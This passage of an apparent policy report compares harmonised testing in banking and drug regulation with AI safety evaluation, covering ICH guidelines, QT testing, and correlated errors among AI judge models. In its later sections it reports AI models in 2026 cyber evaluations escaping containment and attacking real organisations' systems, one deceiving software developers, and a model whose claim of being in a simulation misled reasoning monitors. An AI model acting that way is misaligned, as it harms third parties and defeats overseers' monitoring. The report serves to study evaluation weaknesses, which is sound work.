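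It may be hard to tell whether common capital rules make banks fail together. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, says that banks now disclose less about their own stress tests, and less often. The results of the Fed's test can't answer the question either. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that large banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since a reform in 2020. That could mean that the banks were stronger, that the imagined recession was easier on them, or that they had learned what the test rewards.

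Countries are also applying the Committee's latest rules at different speeds. The EU has applied most of the 2017 package since January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor until 2030, but it postponed the new rules for trading. British regulators chose to start in January 2027. In the United States, three agencies issued new capital proposals in March 2026 and dropped a stricter plan from 2023, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes note in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the proposals set no deadline. In *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders* (2026), Koyluoglu expects the proposals to reduce the capital that American banks need.

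Christie doubts in *Basel Under Siege* that even an American retreat would end efforts to set common rules, because international banking standards are technical and change slowly. A retreat would bring more variety, but hardly the kind Romano proposed, in which other countries review a departure from the common rules before it happens. If European banks complain that American rivals need less capital, European governments will be under pressure to relax their rules too, and the rules could converge again on lower capital requirements.

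## What has harmonised drug testing gained and missed?

Drug regulators in many countries accept the same tests but decide separately whether to approve a drug. The common tests have saved much repeated work, although one of them probably led companies to abandon some harmless compounds. Regulators' separate decisions rarely end in lasting disagreement. The most famous example in favour of deciding separately dates from 1960, thirty years before regulators began to harmonise their tests.

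### Thalidomide and the second opinion

Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women also took for morning sickness, though nobody had studied that use, according to Global Health NOW. West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960. The American company Merrell regarded US approval as a formality because the drug was already sold elsewhere, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner, as she recalls in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

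Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide. Merrell had sent too few reports, and most were doctors' testimonials instead of proper studies, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Early in 1961 she read in the British Medical Journal that some long-term users had developed painful nerve damage in their hands and feet, which gave her another reason to refuse. Later that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed thousands of babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, caused by samples Merrell had given to doctors for trials or by pills bought abroad.

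This is good evidence that a regulator should not treat foreign sales as proof of safety. It is weaker evidence that a second review catches what a first one missed, because West Germany and Britain did not require government approval before a new drug was sold, so Kelsey's was one of the first serious reviews of thalidomide. She also did not discover the birth defects. She held the drug back because the evidence for it was poor, and the evidence against it then came from patients in other countries.

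She was also lucky that this was only her second application, because it gave her time to study the drug. If the FDA took no action within 60 days, a drug went on sale automatically. Earlier news from Europe would have helped her too. Pharmacies there had begun to require prescriptions for thalidomide because of the nerve damage, but the FDA didn't hear about it for months, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Regulators can exchange warnings like this quickly and still make their own decisions.

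Kelsey's caution would have harmed patients if thalidomide had been safe and useful. Patients also suffer when a regulator delays a good drug, but nobody can identify them afterwards.

### The harmonisation council

After thalidomide, many governments began to require proof that new drugs were safe, but each wrote its own rules. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States had to repeat many slow and expensive procedures in each. In April 1990, regulators and industry associations from all three met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

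The council had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Industry associations are members alongside regulators, and company experts help write the guidelines. EFPIA, the European industry association, has experts in more than 30 working and discussion groups. To join, a national regulator must apply at least the council's guidelines on testing a medicine's shelf life, manufacturing active ingredients and running clinical trials, according to SBE News (2025).

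A guideline goes through five steps. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a draft, the council endorses it, and regulators invite comments in their regions. The regulators then adopt a final text, without a vote from industry, and each regulator implements it. The council published a draft guideline on shelf-life testing in April 2025 and the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). Regulators now have to implement it.

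Regulators that belong to the council have to implement its guidelines, according to the engineering association ISPE. This is a stronger obligation than any in the AI safety institutes' Network. Council guidelines also often set exact numbers. That fits the environmental study's finding that binding rules bring policy settings closer together.

According to the FDA, the council has issued about 70 guidelines, and its aims include preventing duplicate clinical trials and reducing animal testing. For example, members agreed to ask for six-month toxicity studies in rats instead of 12-month ones. Since 1998, regulators have been able to accept trials from abroad if a smaller "bridging" study shows that the results apply to their own population. Companies now send most of the same material to every member in one electronic format.

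When regulators all accept the same study length, they can also all miss the same harm. If a drug harms rats only in the seventh month, no regulator will see it in these studies, though the longer studies companies run to look for cancer may still reveal it.

### A common test for a heart risk

The council's test for one kind of heart risk shows that a shared method can prevent harm but can also have drawbacks. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate electrically and recover. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can trigger torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can be fatal. By 2000, several widely used medicines had left the American market for this reason, including the allergy pill terfenadine and the heartburn drug cisapride. A trial with a few thousand patients may not include a single case of torsades,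 so regulators needed a warning sign they could measure in every volunteer.

In May 2005 the council completed two guidelines, S7B for laboratory and animal studies and E14 for studies in people. Most of the drugs that companies had withdrawn because of torsades affected the heart by blocking the same potassium channel, hERG, according to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*. Under S7B, companies therefore check whether a new compound blocks this channel and whether it lengthens the QT interval in animals.

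E14 introduced the "thorough QT study", which *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes in detail. Healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the interval. The dose must be high enough to match the unusually high blood levels that some patients reach, for example because their kidneys remove the drug slowly. The company must show that the drug lengthens the interval by less than 10 milliseconds on average. An increase of that size would not be dangerous in a healthy volunteer, but it could be in a patient with heart disease. A drug that fails can still reach the market, though patients in later trials usually need closer heart monitoring.

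A drug passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its estimated effect is below 10 milliseconds. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2. The upper end is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or about 7.3, so the drug passes. If a smaller study gives the same estimate with a standard error of 4, the upper end is about 10.6 and the drug fails. A company therefore cannot get a drug passed by running a study too weak to find anything. Moxifloxacin provides a second check, because if researchers cannot detect its known effect, they have no grounds for saying that the new drug has none. In AI evaluation, by contrast, a weak test often makes a dangerous model look safe.

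The method seems to catch dangerous drugs very well. According to Ji and colleagues, no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the FDA adopted the guidelines. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* credits hERG screening with effectively eliminating the risk of approving such a drug. Lester (2021) also considers the common approach a success in *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*. Ji and colleagues work for the FDA and Lester for a company that runs drug trials, so they have reasons to favour it, but a drug's withdrawal would be hard to hide. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the guidelines, since companies also got better at avoiding molecules that block hERG.

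### False alarms and slow repairs

The same screening has wrongly marked many drugs as dangerous, because hERG is only one of several channels that control the heart's recovery. The blood pressure drug verapamil blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects largely cancel out. A company that discovered verapamil today and looked only at hERG might drop it before testing it in people. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* reports that when researchers compared laboratory and animal results for 150 drugs with thorough QT studies in people, they found many false positives.

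Nobody knows how many useful drugs patients have lost in this way, because companies seldom explain why they abandon a compound. The guidelines did not require companies to reject every compound that blocked hERG, and S7B called for assessing several kinds of evidence together. But companies are tempted to screen out compounds with a cheap early test rather than pay for an expensive study later. Ji and colleagues mention another concern, that so much attention to the QT interval may lead scientists to overlook other toxic effects.

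The council made the method more flexible in 2015, when it accepted a statistical model of how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. The model uses data from all doses, so it needs fewer people. In the reports that Ji and colleagues reviewed, studies that relied on it had a median of 35 to 67 percent fewer volunteers, depending on their design. Companies can also apply it to their early trials and often avoid a separate QT study.

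In 2022 the council also began to accept a "double negative" to support limited human data. A drug is double negative if it has a low risk of blocking hERG and does not lengthen the QT interval in animals. Companies now have three ways to test a drug.

| Type of study | What researchers compare the drug with | Amount of drug in the blood | Share of 424 reports to the FDA, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
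| Thorough QT study | Placebo and moxifloxacin | At least the highest level expected in patients | 47% |
| Early trials as a substitute | Placebo | Twice that level, or that level with a double negative | 26% |
| Alternative study, mostly for cancer drugs | No comparison required | At least the usual level in patients | 27% |

The Covid drug Paxlovid shows how the second type works. In ten volunteers, blood levels of its new ingredient, nirmatrelvir, reached only 1.5 times the highest level expected in patients, not twice that level. But nirmatrelvir hardly blocked hERG in the laboratory and did not lengthen the QT interval in monkeys, and the FDA accepted the three results together. The tests helped make up for one another's weaknesses, as the testers in mixed pairs did in the railway software experiment.

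Independent reviewers are still useful when everyone accepts the same models. The thorough QT study of macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing hormone deficiency, used a single high dose. A common model of the drug's delayed effect on the QT interval would have predicted less lengthening at lower doses, but an FDA reviewer checked a separate trial with three doses and found that the interval changed in the same way at all three.

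The first major repair to the original guideline came after ten years, and the double negative came after seventeen. That pace would be far too slow for tests of AI models.

### The exclusion of women

In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. After thalidomide, officials feared that drugs could harm unborn children. Companies could include these women in later trials once they had some evidence of a drug's safety and benefits. But early trials help determine the dose, and for sixteen years companies gathered much of this evidence from men. When the FDA reversed the policy in 1993, it acknowledged that drugs had in effect been fitted to middle-aged white men, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026).

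In January 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten prescription drugs that companies had withdrawn since 1997. Eight posed greater health risks to women than to men. Four of these may have harmed more women because doctors prescribed them more often to women. The other four were riskier for women even though both sexes used them widely. Three of those four, including terfenadine and cisapride, could cause torsades, to which women are more prone because they naturally have longer QT intervals.

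The audit shows that differences between the sexes matter, but it does not show that the restriction caused the harm. One of the eight drugs went on sale in 1973, before the restriction, and four in 1996 or later, after the FDA had lifted it. Some of those four may have gone through early trials while the restriction was in force. Early trials are also usually too small to reveal a rare effect like torsades, even when women take part.

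This gap came from an American restriction that began thirteen years before the council existed, so international harmonisation did not create it. But the restriction probably affected patients elsewhere, because companies that hoped to sell a drug in the United States designed their trials to suit the FDA and then submitted the results to other regulators. A gap in the data can therefore spread even if no other government adopts the rule that caused it.

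The council did little to correct it. It wrote guidelines on testing drugs in older people and children, but in the 2000s it decided that women did not need a separate guideline. It did not publish a draft guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding women in trials until 2025, more than sixty years after thalidomide.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, had a similar problem. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In 2020 researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad notes that other researchers had documented the fault in 2005 but nobody had fixed it. Gaikwad compares both medical cases with AI tests that cover English better than other languages.

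### Same evidence, separate decisions

A drug's developer may send nearly the same evidence to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but each agency reviews it separately. Kashoki and colleagues (2019), who were officials at the two agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91 percent at first and on 98 percent after companies had sent more data or asked for another review, according to Paquet.

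The first figure is weaker evidence that the agencies think alike than it looks, because both approve most applications. If each approved 90 percent of them at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The reasons for their decisions are better evidence. In *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, Brennan (2019) reports that they raised remarkably similar scientific questions about the same drugs. When the FDA approved a drug only on its second review, it had usually just received data that the EMA had seen in its first. Many of the early disagreements therefore arose because the agencies had seen different evidence.

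EMA attributes the agreement partly to closer cooperation since 2003. The two agencies have joint groups on subjects such as cancer drugs, vaccines and statistics, but these do not make joint decisions. The explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparable figures from before 2003, so it cannot confirm it.

The muscular dystrophy drug ataluren was one of two drugs on which the agencies still disagreed at the end. It failed to meet the main goal of its trial but seemed to help a subgroup of patients that researchers picked out afterwards. The EMA supported conditional approval in 2014, which gave patients access while the company ran another trial, but the FDA did not approve the drug. The later trial also failed, and ataluren eventually lost its European authorisation, according to *From molecular correction to functional rescue*. The FDA was right to doubt the evidence, but the European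 decision was not necessarily careless, because boys with the disease had few other treatments. The agencies gave different weight to the chance that ataluren would work.

They have disagreed in the other direction too. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients who took it in a trial went to hospital less often. The EMA's experts concluded that the main study did not show this benefit. The agencies also work differently. The FDA routinely reanalyses individual patients' data, while the EMA has traditionally relied more on the company's own analysis.

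Other comparisons also suggest that shared data leave room for separate judgement. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer drugs that the EMA approved after the FDA. For 19 of them, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis. The Australian regulator matched the FDA completely on 5 of 18 drugs, and it reviewed those 5 no faster than the rest. *New drug submissions in Canada* found five cases in which Canadian and European regulators considered the same information. In two of them, the EMA approved the drug but the company withdrew its Canadian application. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

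Agreement also seems lower when the evidence is early. The FDA and EMA reached the same decision on only about two-thirds of requests for special support for promising drugs, according to Schneider (2022), in *Study*. The two programmes' rules may explain some of this difference, but AI safety institutes, which often have to judge limited evidence, should expect to disagree more often than drug regulators do about final approvals.

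Comparing the lists of drugs approved by the FDA and the EMA overstates how much the agencies disagree about the science, because some drugs are missing from a list for business reasons. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 of them had no European authorisation, but the EMA had refused only nine. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies had never applied for most of the others, perhaps because they expected too little profit.

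Separate reviews are not fully independent either. Of 17 breast cancer drugs that both the FDA and the EMA approved, the FDA approved 15 first, and its approval came a median of about a year earlier, according to *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*. European reviewers therefore often know the FDA's decision. This could tempt them to follow it, but they can also read the FDA's published reasons and sometimes have newer data.

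Both agencies still depend mainly on trials that the company designed and paid for. If those trials leave out the patients a drug is most likely to harm, both agencies may miss the danger even if they review the evidence carefully. AI safety institutes may avoid this problem because they can run their own tests, but an institute that only reviews another institute's logs would still have it.

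## Do AI evaluators already share blind spots?

AI evaluators already share suppliers, test questions and judge models, and some of them have made the same mistakes as a result. The evidence is strongest for suppliers and judge models. In 2026 a fault at one testing company affected four AI developers, and several experiments show that judge models from different companies make many of the same errors. Researchers have shown that many testers depend on a few datasets of test questions, but not that any tester missed a danger because of it. A model might also fool many testers at once by recognising their tests, but this is only an inference.

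### One testing company, four developers

The security company Irregular measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, a model must break into a machine on a mock network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers turn off the model's safeguards for these tests to measure its full abilities, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

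The mock network was supposed to be isolated, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left it connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Some models that could not reach their mock target found real organisations online and attacked them instead.

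Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular called the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google later confirmed that its model had broken into three companies' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular said this was part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

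| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during an Irregular test |
| April | The first of Anthropic's three other incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI reports that its models escaped from a different test |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
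| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents |
| Early August | Meta and OpenAI acknowledge incidents in Irregular's tests |
| September | Anthropic reports the January incident, and Google confirms its own |

The fault therefore went unnoticed for about six months, though the connection may not have been open throughout. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's dates for its own models are more reliable. The organisations under attack did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed anything.

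Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident because it left out some runs with internet access. In September Anthropic said it had since scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four. Irregular has declined to say whether the fault affected any of its other clients.

This is the clearest known case of a common-cause failure in AI testing. Anthropic uses outside testers partly for their independence. Irregular was independent of Anthropic, but it also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, so its tests for the four developers were not independent of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI may even have shared a faulty test item. In one exercise, Anthropic's model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI's model also compromised a website that shared its target's name.

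The shared dependence and the shared error are therefore both well established, but the error was a failure to contain the models. None of the companies' accounts shows that the error made a model look less dangerous than it was. The error also involved a supplier that developers hired, and nothing links it to the Network's methods.

Two other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped from a properly sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report of this prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it discovered a different fault.

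The UK AI Security Institute reported the other incident, which happened in its own tests, on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real software developers, some of which involved deceiving them. There was no hidden internet connection to find, so the institute and Irregular's clients did not share a fault. However, both tested Mythos 5 and saw it act recklessly to complete a task.

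Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. These organisations should normally run tests without internet access, check the isolation before each evaluation, state clearly what is off limits and monitor the model in real time. Irregular has cut off internet access altogether for now, according to Semafor, and is writing its own paper on containment.

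These measures should make another such incident less likely. They also make outside testers more alike, and testers who all work offline will learn less about how a model behaves online. Anthropic allows exceptions only where it and the tester can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its task.

### The same questions and the same gaps

Testers who use the same public benchmarks share the gaps in those benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by 22 capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. A question could belong to more than one category.

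| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to act without human oversight | 5 |
| Evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

A single dataset, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), accounted for 96.4 percent of the bias testing. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics, such as race and gender, mostly from a Western point of view. Prandi and colleagues point out that it has gaps in how it covers combinations of characteristics, so evaluators who rely on BBQ alone might all miss a prejudice that affects only women of a certain ethnic group.

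The large numbers can also be misleading. Most of the questions about making up facts come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and any wrong answer counts as a made-up fact. A model that lacks knowledge therefore gets the same mark as one that invents facts.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of these results. BBQ was the only one of the six designed to test for bias, so it was bound to supply most of the bias questions. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biological security test, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The zeros show that popular general benchmarks do not test for loss of control, but other tests may.

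In fact, several newer benchmarks do. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents and found six that were mainly about autonomy and control, including tests of self-replication and resistance to shutdown. But the 40 have a lot in common:

- 34 put the agent in an artificial "sandbox" instead of a more realistic copy of a working system, and only one used live websites
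- 26 gave it a fixed, limited set of tools
- 24 measured only safety, so an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything
- none was mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent still behaves safely when the user rephrases a request.

Twelve of the 40 also use the same main measure, the share of attacks that succeed. Li and colleagues call this overlap a "local metric monoculture".

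Their own experiment is evidence against a wider monoculture. They ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them for safety. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20, for example, carried out harmful requests most often but was the best at resisting hidden instructions in files and web pages.

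The low agreement among the four benchmarks is only partly reassuring, because they cover three different dangers. A model can easily be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are the most useful pair to compare, because both test whether models ignore hidden instructions. No attack succeeded against ten of the models in InjecAgent's 50 cases, but attacks on the same ten models succeeded at least half the time in AgentDojo. If every institute had used only InjecAgent, all of them would have concluded that these models were fairly safe from such attacks.

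AgentDojo's results may also be flawed, since three of the strongest models surprisingly failed every time. Li and colleagues consider the result genuine because models ranked similarly across most of the benchmark's settings, but a mistake in how they ran or scored the test could have affected every setting. Either way, the disagreement between benchmarks gives testers a reason to investigate that they would not have had with only one.

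Testers can also share a blind spot because they access the model in the same way. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) say that most evaluators send questions through a developer's programming interface and record one answer to each. The researchers put 401 questions from the BBQ and SafetyBench benchmarks to the same OpenAI model through this interface and through the ChatGPT website. They asked each question three times, with and without web search.

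Average accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points between the programming interface and the website. But turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and the model gave inconsistent answers to up to 21 percent of questions when they were repeated. It also sometimes refused a question in one setting and answered it in another. An institute that tests only through the programming interface could therefore report that a model refuses a request that it accepts on the website. The study covers one model from one company, so the gap may differ for other models.

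Researchers have shown that many testers depend on the same test questions and access methods. The claim that this has caused several institutes to miss the same danger is an inference. Institutes may have private tests that fill the gaps, especially for weapons and cyberattacks.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Evaluators who use judge models from different companies may still find that the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared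 with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company were more alike, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

Some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, so models could agree on them without having much else in common. This seems to happen often in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote usually missed the right answer when most of the other models agreed on a wrong one.

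In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) looked at how much of this agreement comes from hard questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

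Kohli then calculated how well the panel would have done if its members' errors were independent after accounting for the difficulty of each pair. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall on this dataset. Some things seem to be hard for the models but not for people. However, Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

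A simple formula shows how much a panel of this kind is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many similar judges Kohli added, the panel could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

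Newer and better models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time on a general dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time, the second will make about 60 percent of the first one's mistakes.

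The table compares several panels on the general dataset and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training.

| Panel | Worth in independent judges (general dataset) | Majority vote correct, general | Majority vote correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| 3 Gemini models | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These 6 leading models together | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
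| All 11 models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Leading models shared few errors with the small ones, so mixing them made the panel more independent. On the general dataset, however, the three leading models from different companies gave the most accurate verdicts, because the small models were often wrong. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did best, but only by a few points. Independence therefore helps, but an evaluator who gives up too much accuracy for it will get worse results.

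Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 open-weight models. They trained simple programs to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of program and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. That share was 0.5 percent for some pairs and 29 percent for others, and it depended about as much on the two models' accuracy as on the correlation between their errors.

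Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An evaluator asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they have certainly shared an error. The check cannot detect the worse case, in which both models give consistent but wrong answers.

Even using an unusual kind of judge may not avoid shared blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which also grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covers only two decision models and does not establish why the errors matched.

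### What this means for institutes that use judge models

Institutes have good reason to choose the most capable judges they can afford, but those judges are also the most alike. If ten institutes chose ten different judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, their combined verdicts would be worth about as much as those of 1.7 independent judges. An outsider who saw all ten agree and assumed the verdicts were independent would be far too confident in the result.

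Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though the Network suggests measuring it in its guidance. Human graders are much better at exposing errors that all the judges make, such as the leniency of both judges in the Network's agent test.

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even when the comparison accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41 percent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks wrong answers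 correct when it would have given them too.

In a safety test, an AI judge that does not recognise a piece of advice as dangerous may pass a model that gives it. If newer versions of the judge and competing judges also miss the danger, switching to one of them will not fix the problem.

These experiments are direct evidence that leading judge models share errors, but applying that evidence to the institutes takes some inference, because the Network has not named the judges in its agent test and most of the experiments concern logic, general knowledge or people's preferences. Recognising dangerous help with a weapon is a different task. Judges might be better at it, or worse because developers train models to avoid the subject.

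### Models that recognise a test

Testers that share no tools can also miss the same danger because of the model itself, if it can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency but hides it whenever it recognises a test, which happens 30 percent of the time. If ten institutes each test the model, and its chances of recognising each test are independent, the chance that it recognises all ten is about six in a million. If it relies on a sign that is present in all ten tests or in none of them, that chance is 30 percent.

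Signs that a test setting is artificial could be common across evaluations. Most agent benchmarks use sandboxes with a limited set of tools, and scenario writers often invent companies, employees and files in similar ways. An institute could write all its own software and questions and still create a setting that looks as artificial to a model as everyone else's.

The best evidence from 2026 comes from the incidents in Irregular's tests, although some models there made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Its reasons included that it did not recognise the authorities behind some genuine security certificates and that the computers gave the year as 2026. Neither sign was specific to Irregular, so a model that reasons this way could reach the same conclusion in any institute's test, or outside a test.

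It is not clear how much this stated belief influenced the model. In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that explanation as too confident. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown only that evidence, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. The model's claim to be in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse.

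Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident to test its newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave the same way in the real world, or they might have been willing only because they recognised a test. More runs of the same simulation, by Anthropic or by institutes that copied it, could not show which explanation is right.

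Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents in the test but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody could be harmed. If several institutes used judges that read the same reasoning, those judges could all make the same mistake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

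This evidence comes from one developer's models and a handful of incidents. It shows that models reason about whether they are being tested and that this reasoning can mislead a monitor. The claim that a model could hide the same danger from many institutes at once is still an inference. It is hard to check because someone would have to compare the model's behaviour in the institutes' tests with its behaviour elsewhere.

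Anthropic says that it saw no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks of Mythos 5 before release, and that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Irregular's faulty test created those conditions by accident. But not every evaluator missed the problem, since the British institute saw similar recklessness from the model in a separate environment with real internet access.

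## What should institutes share, and what should they keep different?

Institutes need to share something to compare results and find one another's bugs, but using the same judge model or supplier can lead them to make the same mistakes. They can get most of the benefits of cooperation by agreeing on how to report tests and sharing their logs with one another. They have much less to gain from agreeing on which dangers to look for, which questions to ask or who grades the answers.

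### What coordination gains

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes' mathematics scores nearly matched after they corrected differences in their settings, which is direct evidence that coordination makes results comparable. Reporting results in the same way also stops readers from inferring differences that may not exist. Canada's ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, whose long-run score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. The same calculation gives about 79 to 92 percent for a model that answers 87 correctly, so the test does not establish which model is better.

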